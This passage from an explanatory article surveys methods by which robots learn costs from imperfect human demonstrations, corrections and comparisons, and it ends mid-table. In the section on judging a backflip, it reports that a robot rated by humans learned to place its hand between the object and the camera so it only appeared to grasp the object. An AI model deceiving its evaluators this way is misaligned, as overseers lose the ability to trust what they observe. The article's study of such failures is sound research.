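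For example, suppose a robot has only the table feature, pushes have two dimensions, and λ = 1. If a person pushes 5 units down and 1 sideways, their squared effort is 26, when 25 would have lowered the arm just as much, so β̂ is 1. If another person pushes 1 unit down and 5 sideways, their squared effort is also 26, but 1 would have been enough, so β̂ is 0.04. The second person was probably trying to change something other than the height. The model assumes that people don't waste effort, so effort that doesn't affect the robot's known features suggests that a feature is missing.

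The robot then converts β̂ into a probability p that its features explain the push, and updates its weights:

$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha\,p\,\bigl(\Phi(\xi_{\text{bent}})-\Phi(\xi_{\text{planned}})\bigr)$$

Here α sets the size of the update. If the push lowers the table total, the bracket is negative for that feature, so the table weight rises. Setting p = 1 gives the standard method, which learns in full from every push, and setting p = 0 leaves the weights unchanged.

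To find typical values of β̂, the researchers told 12 new people to adjust the cup's height, its distance from the person or its angle, and recorded single pushes. They then recomputed β̂ as if the robot knew different sets of features. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature that the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). Pushes aimed at an unknown feature still changed the known ones noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have adjusted weights the person did not mean to change.

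Another 12 people took part in the main study, which had a 2×2 design. It varied the learning method (the standard one or the one that estimates β) and whether the robot's model included the feature that needed correcting. In two tasks the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. Its model included the relevant feature in one task of each pair. Every participant did all four tasks with both methods.

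The researchers measured regret, the difference in feature totals between the ideal trajectory and the robot's actual one. When the feature was missing, estimating β significantly reduced regret (p = 0.001). When the robot knew the feature, regret did not differ significantly (p = 0.9991), so there was no sign that the extra caution made learning worse. The weights also fluctuated less when the feature was missing (p = 0.0025).

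In a questionnaire, participants reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. These ratings fit what the method can do, since it stops the robot from learning the wrong thing but can't teach it to keep the cup upright if it has no feature for the cup's angle.

The study provides little evidence about unintuitive features, because participants watched the desired trajectory before each task and knew exactly what to aim for. However, when the robot's model included the feature, β̂ varied widely across the recorded pushes, which Bobu and colleagues attribute to differences in how well people made corrections. A clumsy push towards a known goal can therefore produce a low β̂, and the robot may ignore a correction it should have learned from.

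### A badly shown feature can look like a missing one

The same problem is worse for demonstrations of features that people find hard to show. The toy case from the previous section, in which a person who cares only about height lowers the cup gradually, makes this clear. Suppose the learner now considers four values of β instead of assuming 0.1. The table gives the probability of a gradual descent under each pair:

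| What the person cares about | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height only | 30% | 9% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Steps only | 43% | 83% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Both | 38% | 57% | 94% | almost 100% |

If all 12 pairs start out equally probable, the learner's belief in "height only" falls to about 6%, the same as with the fixed β. Estimating β doesn't help here because the person's mistake looks like competent pursuit of another goal. "Steps only" and "both" explain the descent very well at the highest β, so the learner gives no warning that the demonstration is poor.

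Suppose that height is the only feature on the list. The gradual descent is the worst of the three paths for height, so the lowest β fits best and the warning goes off. The learner would have got the same warning if the person had been avoiding their own body, so an engineer might spend a long time looking for a missing feature when the right one was already on the list.

A poorly demonstrated feature and a missing feature both lead to one of two results. If another feature on the list happens to fit the movement, the learner attributes the movement to that feature, as it did with the laptop. If none fits, the learner's confidence falls. The 2020 table demonstration was somewhere in between. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell these two problems apart.

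Adding the suspected feature and running the inference again doesn't settle the question either. If confidence rises, the new feature may be what the person wanted, or it may just describe their mistake. In the toy case, an engineer who started with height alone and then added squared steps would see confidence rise sharply, even though the person doesn't care about steps.

This is a good reason for a robot to ask about demonstrations it can't explain rather than ignore them. A robot that ignored them would discard every attempt to teach it minimum energy. The answer to a question such as "Were you trying to keep the cup low?" gives it information that the movement doesn't contain.

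Flexible cost functions make the warning even less reliable. With only three features, many movements are far from optimal for every θ. A neural network can find a cost that makes almost any single movement look near-optimal, so β stays high and the learner doesn't detect the problem. Bobu and colleagues call this perhaps the biggest limitation of their work. They expect that a large and varied set of demonstrations would eventually rule out each wrong cost, since one wrong cost is less likely to fit all of them. But the demonstrations lack the necessary variety when everyone makes the same mistake. For example, a hundred gradual descents from different shelves are still compatible with a preference for small steps.

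### Estimating how skilled each person is

Using a single β for everybody also discards information about each person's skill. In the laptop task, two careless participants lowered the learner's confidence in all 12 demonstrations. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) instead estimates a separate skill level for each person. Its method, ILEED, copies behaviour and doesn't infer a cost. It requires a record of who gave each demonstration, but no ratings of their skill.

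ILEED describes every state with a short list of numbers for the skills that the state requires, and every person with a list of how strong they are in each skill. It multiplies the matching entries, adds them up and squeezes the result into a number ρ between 0 and 1, the person's expertise in that state. It then assumes that people mix the best behaviour with random choice:

$$P(a\mid s)=\rho\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho}{|A|}$$

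Here π* is the best policy (a rule for choosing actions), and |A| is the number of available actions. With four actions and ρ = 0.2, a person takes the best action 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. For continuous movements, actions scatter more widely around the best ones when ρ is lower. Training adjusts the policy, the skills and the state descriptions together until the recorded actions are as probable as possible.

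ILEED can pick out one expert from a very poor group, as long as the others err at random. In a simulated world with obstacles, one of ten demonstrators acted almost perfectly and the other nine almost randomly. ILEED's policy scored 0.91 out of 1, while ordinary copying scored 0.18.

The gains with human data were smaller. The demonstrations came from six people of varying skill, who operated a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. Averaged over seven mixes of these demonstrations, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time and the strongest copying method 61.6%. Both succeeded 78.0% of the time when they used all the demonstrations. In a separate test on chess endgames, ILEED estimated the skill of five groups of players without using their ratings. Its estimates rose with the ratings, though those for the top two groups were almost equal.

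Even when errors are random, ILEED may not recover the best policy, because a group of demonstrators that is fairly good at one policy can produce the same actions as a group that is worse at another. Beliaev and colleagues prove that ILEED avoids this confusion if its state descriptions are correct and the skills that different states require overlap in the right way.

A shared, systematic error breaks ILEED's central assumption. In its model, the best action is also the most common one for any ρ above zero, so ILEED treats a common habit as good behaviour. Suppose that 12 people can either drop a cup or lower it gradually, and nine lower it gradually. If lowering it is best, the nine can be experts, who choose the best action with probability 1, and the other three can be choosing at random, with probability ½ each. The probability of all 12 choices is then ⅛. If dropping it is best, the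 nine must be the ones choosing at random, and the probability is 1/512, which is 64 times lower. Even if dropping the cup is actually best, ILEED would therefore copy the gradual descent and rate the three people who dropped it as unskilled.

Beliaev and colleagues did not test this situation, and they leave errors other than random scatter to future work. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) extends skill estimation to reward learning. If its method also models mistakes as extra randomness, it will have the same weakness.

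### Learning from which demonstrations are better

ILEED can combine the strengths of several people, but if nobody ever lowers the cup early, there is no such behaviour to find. Ranking-based methods try to work out what would have been better than anything in the demonstrations. In T-REX, a method by Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, the learner receives demonstrations in order from worst to best. It trains a neural network to give higher total rewards R to the better ones, using the model

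$$P(\xi_j\text{ is better than }\xi_i)=\frac{e^{R(\xi_j)}}{e^{R(\xi_i)}+e^{R(\xi_j)}}$$

A robot then searches for behaviour that maximizes the learned reward, which can score higher than every demonstration.

The toy case shows why a ranking can be valuable. Suppose people have demonstrated only the gradual and middle paths, and somebody who cares only about height correctly says that the middle one is better. The gradual path has the lower cost under "steps only" (20 against 36) and, narrowly, under "both" (35 against 38). Only the "height only" weights agree with the ranking, and a robot using them would drop the cup, even though nobody had demonstrated that.

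But the ranking has to be mostly right. On one simulated task, T-REX coped well when up to about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. These errors came from swapping neighbouring trajectories at random, so they don't resemble the errors people would make if they shared a belief that smoother is better. When the researchers paid online workers to compare recordings of video games, the workers' choices matched the true scores for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

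A follow-up method, D-REX, produces the ranking automatically. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, set out these steps:

1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrations.
2. Make the copy worse by replacing some of its actions with random ones, at several noise levels.
3. Record trajectories at each level, and rank those with less noise above those with more.
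4. Learn a reward from this ranking with T-REX.
5. Train a new policy to maximize that reward.

The reasoning is that the demonstrator probably intended whatever disappears as noise increases. D-REX assumes that the demonstrations are better than random behaviour and that more noise makes them worse.

The demonstrations in the experiments came from partly trained programs, not people. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine simulated tasks. On a running task, for example, it scored 973, compared with 188 for the demonstration. It failed on the game Pong, averaging −9.5 against the demonstrator's 3.7. On another game, its very high score came from a known loophole.

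The paper also gives a condition under which the robot is guaranteed to outperform the demonstrator. The demonstrator must fall short of the best behaviour by more than the sum of two terms. The first is the difference in feature totals between the robot's final behaviour and the best behaviour. The second is the largest error in the learned reward multiplied by 2/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount rate. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 200, so the guarantee requires a very accurate learned reward.

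A shared error doesn't necessarily violate D-REX's assumptions, but even a correct ranking may not reveal it. For example, suppose a copy of the gradual descent has so much noise added that the cup moves up or down three units at random at each step. The cup's height stays around 10 on average, so its summed height is about 60 and its summed squared steps are 45. The same sums for the gradual path are 30 and 20, so it is better under all three candidates, and the ranking doesn't rule out any of them.

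This differs from the human ranking because noise only produces comparisons between the demonstrated behaviour and erratic versions of it. The same paper shows that about ten correct comparisons in random directions would rule out 99.9% of the possible weights. The comparisons produced by noise are not in random directions, so even a large number of them may be little help in judging whether the demonstrator's habit was a mistake.

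*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) criticizes D-REX for using only the order of the noise levels. With three trajectories, D-REX's loss places the middle one's reward exactly halfway between the other two, whether the middle noise level is 50% or 1%. Chen and colleagues added noise to well-trained controllers in ten simulated tasks and found that an S-shaped curve fitted the resulting performance almost perfectly.

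Self-supervised reward regression (SSRR) first learns a rough reward and a policy from the poor demonstrations. It adds different amounts of noise to the policy, scores the resulting behavior with the rough reward, and fits an S-shaped curve relating noise to score. It then trains a new reward to match the curve. On three simulated tasks, the final reward's correlation with the true reward averaged about 0.95, compared with about 0.75 for D-REX.

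SSRR also provides the best evidence that a learner can sometimes overcome an error shared by all the demonstrations. The researchers guided a robot arm through five deliberately mediocre table-tennis strokes, all slow, with little topspin and barely clearing the net. After learning from them, the robot's successful strokes were 32% faster than the demonstrations and had significantly more spin. The demonstrations were weak versions of a good stroke, and adding noise made them visibly worse, so the robot could learn what improves a stroke by comparing noisy strokes with clean ones. This comparison doesn't show how to improve when people aim at the wrong thing, and the curve can't correct their mistake because the rough reward comes from the same demonstrations.

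*Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021), a later paper by the same researchers, describes two weaknesses of adding noise. The damage depends on whether the noise hits an important moment, and noise produces only a limited range of bad behaviour. A smooth, deliberate movement towards the wrong goal is unlikely to be in that range. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that in more complex settings, performance may not fall steadily as noise increases. It proposes a method that infers different levels of expertise from mixed demonstrations without assuming a steady fall or using human rankings. This leaves open whether the method could recognize a mistake that all the demonstrators share.

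Noise could even reverse the ranking for energy use. In the earlier example, a robot with a 0.6 m reach swings a 2 kg load around while holding it 0.5 m from its shoulder. Suppose everyone demonstrates the task this way. If noise then bent the elbow to every angle equally often, the load would be only about 0.38 m from the shoulder on average, and holding it up would take less torque. D-REX would rank these noisier movements as worse, so the robot could learn to treat higher holding torque as better.

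## Can people be helped to give better demonstrations?

An algorithm that learns only from people's movements can't reliably correct a mistake that everybody makes. The alternative is to help people give better demonstrations, and the help has to match the reason they don't demonstrate the lowest-cost motion. Better controls may help somebody who can't steer seven joints at once, but not somebody who has the wrong motion in mind.

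### Easier controls

If people know what to show but can't carry it out, a different way of moving the robot might help. *How Should We Teach Robots* compared three ways. Eight people taught a Franka Panda arm to drop a peg into a bowl, touch a measurement point with a probe, and wrap a cable around a fixture. They moved the arm by hand, steered it with a gamepad's joysticks, or used gestures, where the robot followed their closed hand and stopped when they opened it. The researchers then replayed nearly all of the 168 demonstrations at least three times and counted how often the robot completed the task.

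| | Peg | Probe | Cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 88.0%, 17 s | 83.0%, 20 s | 58.1%, 24 s |
| Joystick | 99.2%, 26 s | 80.3%, 39 s | 53.1%, 65 s |
| Gestures | 92.7%, 38 s | 72.2%, 42 s | 48.8%, 75 s |

The times are average demonstration lengths. For cable wrapping, the paper's text gives slightly shorter averages of 61.4 seconds with the joystick and 73.5 seconds with gestures.

Guiding the arm by hand was the fastest method on every task and the most successful on the two harder ones, and all eight people found it the easiest. Bobu and colleagues also used this method in 2020, so a joystick would probably not have improved their table demonstrations. The joystick was the most successful method only on the peg task, which needs little more than a grasp from above.

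Eight people are too few to show whether a difference like 83% against 80% is real. Replaying a recording also tests only whether it completes the task. A gradual descent gets the cup to the right place, so it would pass this test despite its poor table score.

Most of the failed replays came from slips in handling, such as a loose grasp or a badly aligned probe, and few came from misunderstanding the goal. But the paper also describes how someone guiding an arm by hand has to keep track of its whole configuration, and may lead it into a pose that works for the moment but is poorly suited to the next part of the task. People who don't notice this are unlikely to notice how the pose affects the motors' energy use.

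### Feedback on what people can't perceive

A robot can measure some things that a person can't feel and give the person the measurements. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara, 2026) used this kind of feedback for feasibility, meaning whether the robot could follow a demonstrated motion. The 15 participants demonstrated with a handheld gripper instead of moving the robot, so they could move too fast for the robot or beyond its reach.

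The researchers first trained two kinds of neural network on the robot's own movements. One estimates the command that would take the robot from one recorded pose to the next. The other predicts where that command would actually take it. The score for each part of the pose is

$$f_{t,d}=\exp\left(-\frac{\left|\tilde p_{t+1,d}-p_{t+1,d}\right|}{\sigma_f}\right)$$

where p is the pose that the person demonstrated, p̃ is the predicted one, d stands for one of the six position and orientation values, and σ_f sets how strict the score is. The average of the six values is the feasibility at that moment. It is 1 if the robot would end up exactly where the person's hand went, and approaches 0 as the gap grows.

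Five participants saw their path on a screen after each attempt, coloured by feasibility. Five felt the handle vibrate during the motion when feasibility fell too low, and five got both. In one task they moved a peg past an obstacle into a vial, and in the other they traced a circle five times. With feedback, their demonstrations gradually moved inside the robot's workspace in the first task and stayed within its speed limit in the second. The robot then learned to copy them:

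| Feedback | Success, peg | Success, circle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26.7% |
| Screen | 78% | 60% |
| Vibration | 66% | 80% |
| Both | 90% | 88% |

These differences are large, but some of the gain may come from practice, because everyone did the round without feedback first and had demonstrated the peg task 30 times before the feedback started. The full method also discarded infeasible data during training. This step mattered little once the robot had all the demonstrations, since success in the group with both kinds of feedback was 88% on each task without it.

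Judging demonstrations by a score can be misleading, as the vibration group's results on the peg task show. This group had the highest feasibility, but the robot learned less from it than from the other two groups that got feedback. Takahashi and colleagues think its demonstrations were harder to learn from because they varied more from one attempt to the next. People had improved the feasibility score they were getting as feedback while giving up some consistency, which the score didn't measure.

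Feedback can also be as simple as a clearer picture. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 novices to put a mug in a box by controlling a simulated five-fingered robot hand with their own hand. A third saw the robot hand in its real shape. The others saw only dots at its fingertips and joints, with either all 11 dots highlighted or just the five on the thumb and index finger. Each person made 100 attempts.

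The researchers then trained policies on sets of 100 successful demonstrations from each group. One type of policy received depth camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. The other received only the dots and two points on the mug. Some of the policy results in the table are derived from differences reported in the paper.

| What the novices saw | Successful attempts out of 600 | Camera policy | Dot policy |
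|---|---|---|---|
| Real shape | 320 | about 48% | 56% |
| All dots highlighted | 352 | 54% | about 54% |
| Thumb and index finger highlighted | 441 | 46% | 57% |

The last two columns show how often the policy placed the mug within 400 time steps. Of the three drawings, the one that produced by far the most successful demonstrations also produced the worst camera policy and, by a small margin, the best dot policy. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that designers should choose together what the operator sees and what the policy observes.

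This conclusion is plausible but goes a little beyond the data. People who saw the real shape never saw the dots, yet the policy trained on their demonstrations gained almost 9 percentage points from switching to dots, while the policy from the group that saw all the dots highlighted gained nothing. The clearest advantage for the thumb-and-index group was speed. Its dot policy succeeded 39.7% of the time within 200 steps, 14 percentage points more than the next best, but by 1,000 steps it was level with the policy from the real-shape group (70.0% against 69.7%).

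Even the difference between 441 and 320 is less certain than it looks, because it comes from two groups of six people whose individual success rates varied widely, and the researchers didn't test it for significance. The dots also stopped the hand from hiding the mug, and the highlighted ones brightened near it, so it isn't clear which of these helped.

When a robot learns a cost, the features play the same role as observations do when it learns a policy. A drawing or display makes demonstrations more useful only if it helps people control something that the features measure. For example, a clearer view of the mug might help people spill less without helping them get closer to minimum energy use.

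### Coaching people on what the robot needs

Better controls and a better view won't help a person who doesn't know what a good demonstration looks like. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2019) describes a task that is fairly simple for the robot to learn, but success depends critically on how well the teacher understands what the robot has already learned. People can't see what the robot has learned, so researchers have tried showing them.

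Sakr, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Can Everyday Users Efficiently Teach Robots by Demonstrations?*, trained 24 novices to choose where to demonstrate. The novices used a joystick to steer a robot through a flat maze, which it had to learn to get through from any point in a starting zone. After each demonstration, the system tested the learned movement from 56 starting points. It scored each area's uncertainty by how far the robot ended up from the goal and how often it hit something or left the workspace. An augmented-reality headset showed people where uncertainty was highest, and they gave the next demonstration there. After three rounds, they taught the same task and then a new one, both without help.

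The researchers measured teaching efficiency, the share of starting points from which the robot succeeds divided by the number of demonstrations. After training, it rose by 140% to 164% on the original task and by 146% to 198% on the new one, depending on how the headset displayed the uncertainty. The robot's success rate was similar before and after the training, but people needed fewer demonstrations, with the median falling from six or seven to four, and placed them at the corners of the zone. For example, someone who covers 90% of the zone with four demonstrations instead of eight has doubled their efficiency. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so practice may explain part of the gain.

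This kind of coaching could also help people give the varied demonstrations that a neural network needs to learn its features. A robot that highlighted an untested position for the laptop could prompt the one demonstration that separates "avoid the laptop" from "avoid this spot above the table". But a better starting point doesn't improve the motion itself. In a simulation, Sakr and colleagues used their rule to choose the starting points for demonstrations from both a motion planner and a human expert. Efficiency was 33.9% lower with the expert's demonstrations.

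Other studies have coached people in the motion itself, using machine teaching, which works out what training data would lead a learning algorithm to a chosen result. In *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021), 32 people taught a robot simple skills, some with guidance and some without. Those with guidance received a score for their demonstrations, and both their demonstrations and the robot's performance improved. In *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (2024), people saw their own action next to the optimal one as they moved. Their teaching, measured by how closely the robot's learned controller matched the intended one, improved by 79% on average, and by 64% on skills they hadn't trained on.

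Practice alone probably doesn't explain results like these. In a similar study, *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025), guidance significantly improved how people taught the skill they trained on, while a control group without guidance showed no significant change. This is the most encouraging evidence for unintuitive features, because the trained people learned to produce motions they wouldn't have produced on their own, and at least some of that ability carried over to new skills.

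Coaching depends on someone being able to compute the optimal motion. For energy, an engineer with a formula and a good model of the arm can do this, and could show people the early descent or the tucked-in load before asking them for a demonstration. The same is possible in principle for a fixed feature inside a neural network, since an optimizer can search for motions that minimize it. However, the coach can only show the best motion for a single feature, because the best motion overall depends on how much the person cares about each feature, which the robot is trying to learn.

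A robot can also coach people on their individual habits. *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023) used a driving simulator in which the robot learned how each person's demonstrations fell short and gave them feedback. This improved the demonstrations in two respects (p < 0.001), and the robot learned new tasks better as a result (p = 0.045). The improvement in the robot's learning matters more, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

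An earlier version, *MIND MELD*, corrected people's input afterwards without trying to change how they gave it. People turned a steering wheel to show the car what it should have done, but they might turn it too far or not far enough, and too early or too late. After training on data from 76 other people, the system estimated each person's habits from a few calibration tasks with known answers, then adjusted that person's input on new tasks to compensate. With 42 new participants, the car got significantly closer to its goal than with either of two standard methods.

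Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't separate people's errors from their wishes. The calibration tasks offer a practical way around this by supplying the missing outside information. For the table feature, a robot could similarly ask a person to demonstrate only "low", measure how late they bring the cup down, and allow for that delay later. It is an open question whether people are late by the same amount when they also care about other things.

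### What would an energy display do?

None of these studies showed people a robot's energy use or a feature from a learned cost. Takahashi and colleagues came closest to showing a learned feature, since neural networks computed their feasibility score. But feasibility has a plain meaning, and a person can raise it by slowing down or staying in the workspace. A hidden unit in a network may have no plain meaning, and there may be no simple way for a person to raise its value.

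Driving is the closest familiar parallel for energy. Many cars display their fuel use, which drivers can't feel directly, just as a person guiding a robot can't feel its energy use. If a display helped drivers save fuel, that would show that it can change how people operate a machine, but not that they get close to the minimum, which learning a cost requires. Suppose a driver uses 8 litres per 100 km on a route that needs only 6, and a display brings this down to 7.5. The driver saves about 6%, but three quarters of the avoidable fuel use remains. Drivers also have months to learn how their driving affects the display, whereas a person teaching a robot may have only a few minutes.

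The timing of the feedback matters too. A vibrating handle worked well for speed because speed can be judged at each moment, but energy matters as a total over the whole motion. If a person folded the arm to bring a heavy load closer, a live display of power would rise as they began and might discourage them from continuing. Showing the total after each attempt would be less likely to mislead them. In the earlier example, total squared torque was five times higher with the load held out than with it tucked in, so the difference would be easy to see.

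An energy display would probably work best with a few deliberately different practice runs, such as one with the elbow high and one with it low. Even with the display, people would have to try both, just as the walkers in the knee-brace experiment had to experience other step frequencies before they adapted.

Learned features are harder to display because there can be so many of them. If a single gauge showed the invented unit that combined cup height and wrist rotation, a person could learn how the two trade off by experimenting a little. But the networks in guided cost learning computed 20 or 100 features in the simulated tasks, and nobody could follow 100 gauges while giving a demonstration. Even 11 highlighted dots may have been too many in the robot hand study, since the people who saw them reported the highest mental demand of the three groups.

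A single gauge for the total cost would be much easier to read, but the robot can't compute the total cost without the weights, which it has to learn from the demonstrations. It could display its current estimate, but if that estimate is wrong, people who follow the gauge will give demonstrations that confirm the error.

### Teaching to the formula

This last problem affects any score that people try to improve. A demonstration is useful because it carries information about what the person wants. If the person is trying to satisfy the robot's formula, the demonstration mainly reflects what the engineer put into that formula.

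The toy case with the three paths shows how displaying a single feature can make demonstrations worse. Suppose a person cares equally about keeping the cup low and avoiding large steps. Without a display, they would probably lower the cup gradually, which is the best path for those weights. If a display shows summed height, which is 30 for the gradual path and 10 for a sudden drop, a conscientious person learns to lower the cup suddenly. From that one demonstration, the learner becomes about 99% certain that only height matters. Nothing signals the error, because the sudden drop is a perfect demonstration for someone who cares only about height. The robot will then lower cups of coffee suddenly, which the person never wanted.

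Without the display, the learner would have assigned a probability of 38% to the correct answer, "both", and its uncertainty would have been obvious. Showing the score therefore made the demonstration look better but the learned cost worse.

People seem willing to accept a robot's criterion. Some of Merker and colleagues' participants moved the cup as far from the laptop as they could once the robot had mentioned that distance, and a live distance score would presumably have led more people to do so. In the maze study, 8 of the 24 participants thought they had performed worse after the training, although their measured efficiency had improved a great deal. One gave four demonstrations, as the training had suggested, while admitting "I'm not sure I covered 90%". The system was right in that case, but if the table formula were badly chosen, the person's doubts would be more reliable than the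 system.

The risk is smallest when the score measures something everyone wants. Nobody benefits from demonstrating a motion the robot can't follow, so feedback on feasibility is fairly safe. Advice about where to give the next demonstration is also fairly safe, because people can still decide how to move. The risk is greatest when the score measures only one side of a trade-off. Energy is an example, since using less of it may take longer or bring the arm closer to somebody's face.

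A robot can also show people what it has inferred from their demonstrations instead of how well they are demonstrating. *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (2021) describes a headset that draws the robot's possible trajectories over the real scene. If the robot doesn't know whether a cup belongs on the top shelf or the bottom one, the person sees a path to each, and the paths change colour and transparency as the robot's belief changes. After a person demonstrates gradually lowering a cup, the same display could show how the robot would carry one between two high shelves. A person who wanted the cup kept close to the table would see it travelling far above and know that the robot had misunderstood, without needing to know the formula.

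This wouldn't remove the incentive completely. A person who sees that the robot has underestimated how much height matters might exaggerate the next descent. Using the noisily rational model, the robot would interpret the exaggeration as what the person actually wants, and could end up putting too much weight on height. But the person could see that too and exaggerate less, whereas a height score would keep rewarding the drop.

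Another option is to show people the score only during practice. They could learn from a display which motions keep the cup low or save energy, then demonstrate what they want with the display switched off. The machine-teaching studies already separate practice from testing in this way, to find out whether the skill lasts. They can't show whether people's own preferences survive the training, because the researchers chose the skill in advance and counted any departure from it as an error. *MIND MELD* likewise defines the best steering as the shortest path that avoids the obstacles, so a driver who likes to leave more room looks like one who overcorrects. To test whether preferences survive, researchers would have to ask participants before any coaching how they want the cup to move, then check whether the cost learned afterwards still matches their answer.

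## Do comparisons and corrections work where demonstrations fail?

People who can't do a backflip can still recognize one. A robot can therefore use comparisons, where it performs two motions and asks a person which is better, or corrections, where a person watches it work and pushes its arm when it goes wrong. Neither method requires the person to perform the best motion, but both require them to notice when one motion is better than another.

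### Judging a backflip

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach behaviours that people can recognise but not necessarily demonstrate, such as a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A person would find it very hard to steer Hopper's joints through a flip because its body is so unlike a human one.

Hopper began by moving at random. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the one in each pair that looked more like a backflip. A neural network learned a reward that explained the choices, a controller learned to maximize that reward, and its new attempts supplied the next clips. The network used the same exponential formula as T-REX, except that it treated 10% of answers as random, since people sometimes make mistakes even when one option is clearly better. After 900 comparisons, which took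 less than an hour of human time, Hopper could do repeated backflips, landing upright.

The researchers gave this feedback themselves and had no score for the result. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that they also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, which produced a less elegant flip. The method also did well in more controlled tests on simulated robotics tasks with a known reward. In those tests, human answers usually ranged from half as useful as perfectly accurate answers to equally useful. Contractors who didn't know the algorithm gave most of the human answers.

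Comparisons also have the advantage that people judge what the robot should do. A demonstration shows what the person does, which can differ from what they want the robot to do. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, cite research suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves.

But people can only judge what they can see. In another of OpenAI's experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick lines to the picture, which helped people judge depth. A robot that searches for highly rated behaviour tends to find such tricks wherever the person's view is poor.

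### Starting from a demonstration

A comparison has only two possible answers, so it provides at most one bit of information, as much as a fair coin toss. A full demonstration can provide far more, even if it is clumsy. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, therefore combined the two in a method called DemPref:

1. A person gives one or more demonstrations, which the learner uses to form a rough belief about the weights.
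2. The learner searches for two trajectories whose comparison should rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible, whatever the answer.
3. The person chooses one of them.
4. The learner updates its belief with Bayes' rule and returns to step 2.

The belief after the first step is

$$b_0(\theta)\;\propto\;\exp\Bigl(\beta_D\,\theta\cdot\sum_i\Phi(\xi_i)\Bigr)$$

where the ξᵢ are the demonstrations, β_D is the confidence in them, and θ contains reward weights, so higher totals are better. The formula leaves out the sum over all possible trajectories, by which the noisily rational model divides. This makes it quick to compute but crude.

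In the toy case with three paths, one comparison can correct much of the learner's error. After a single gradual descent, the learner's belief in "height only" was 6%. Suppose the learner now asks the person to choose between the gradual path and the drop, so the person doesn't have to think of dropping the cup themselves. With β = 0.1, somebody who cares only about height chooses the drop 88% of the time, somebody who cares about both features 1.4% of the time, and somebody who cares only about steps almost never. If the person chooses the drop, the learner's belief in "height only" rises to 90%.

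If they choose the gradual path instead, the belief falls below 1%. That may well be right, because someone who has seen the drop and still prefers the gradual descent probably didn't want what the table formula rewards. The movements recorded in the 2020 study couldn't show whether people wanted that.

In simulations, DemPref learned as much from one demonstration and 10 comparisons as a method using only comparisons learned from 20 to 35 of them, depending on the task. For the Fetch robot arm, though, starting from three demonstrations worked less well than starting from one. Palan and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce for this arm, and that several poor ones make the learner confident in the wrong answer.

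They then asked 15 people to teach a real Fetch arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block and keeping its hand low. Everyone used two systems, one that learned from five demonstrations and another, DemPref, that learned from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers chose these amounts so that a simulated user would teach both about equally well. People controlled the arm from a keyboard. Afterwards, they watched the robot perform in a rearranged scene, without knowing the weights it had learned.

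Significantly more people thought the DemPref robot did the task better, and significantly more would choose it for a similar task (p = 0.0201 for both). The robot that learned only from demonstrations often didn't try to reach the goal because it had put too much weight on avoiding the block, which was closer to the robot in the new scene.

Several participants complained that the arm was hard to control. One user with extensive experience of controlling robots gave a choppy demonstration that stopped short of the goal, according to the researchers' account for the Stanford AI Lab. Yet people didn't find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = 0.297). The learner needed about 45 seconds to compute each question, so 15 questions meant more than 11 minutes of waiting. One participant also found the comparison questions tricky to understand.

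The study is good evidence that comparisons help people who know what they want but can't steer the arm. It is weaker evidence about features that people can't picture or perceive. Keeping the hand low is similar to the table feature, but participants rated the motion as a whole, so we don't know whether comparisons taught that preference any better.

### Questions that people can answer

DemPref's rule for choosing questions favors those whose answers are hard to predict, so it can pick questions that people can't answer reliably. Suppose a car is learning how fast a person wants it to merge, and any speed from 20 to 30 mph is equally likely. Asking whether the person prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph splits the range in half, but nobody can tell those speeds apart. Bıyık and colleagues, who include several of DemPref's designers, prove that the rule gives its best possible score to a question with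 two identical options.

They replaced it with a rule that maximizes

$$\text{information gain}=H(\text{answer})-\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\bigl[H(\text{answer}\mid\theta)\bigr]$$

H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is how uncertain the person would be about their answer, averaged over the weights they might have. A good question is therefore one whose answer the learner can't predict but the person can give confidently.

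The two rules choose different questions in the toy case. If the three candidates are equally probable and β is 0.1, the possible questions look like this:

| Question | "Height only" chooses the first | "Steps only" chooses the first | "Both" chooses the first | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
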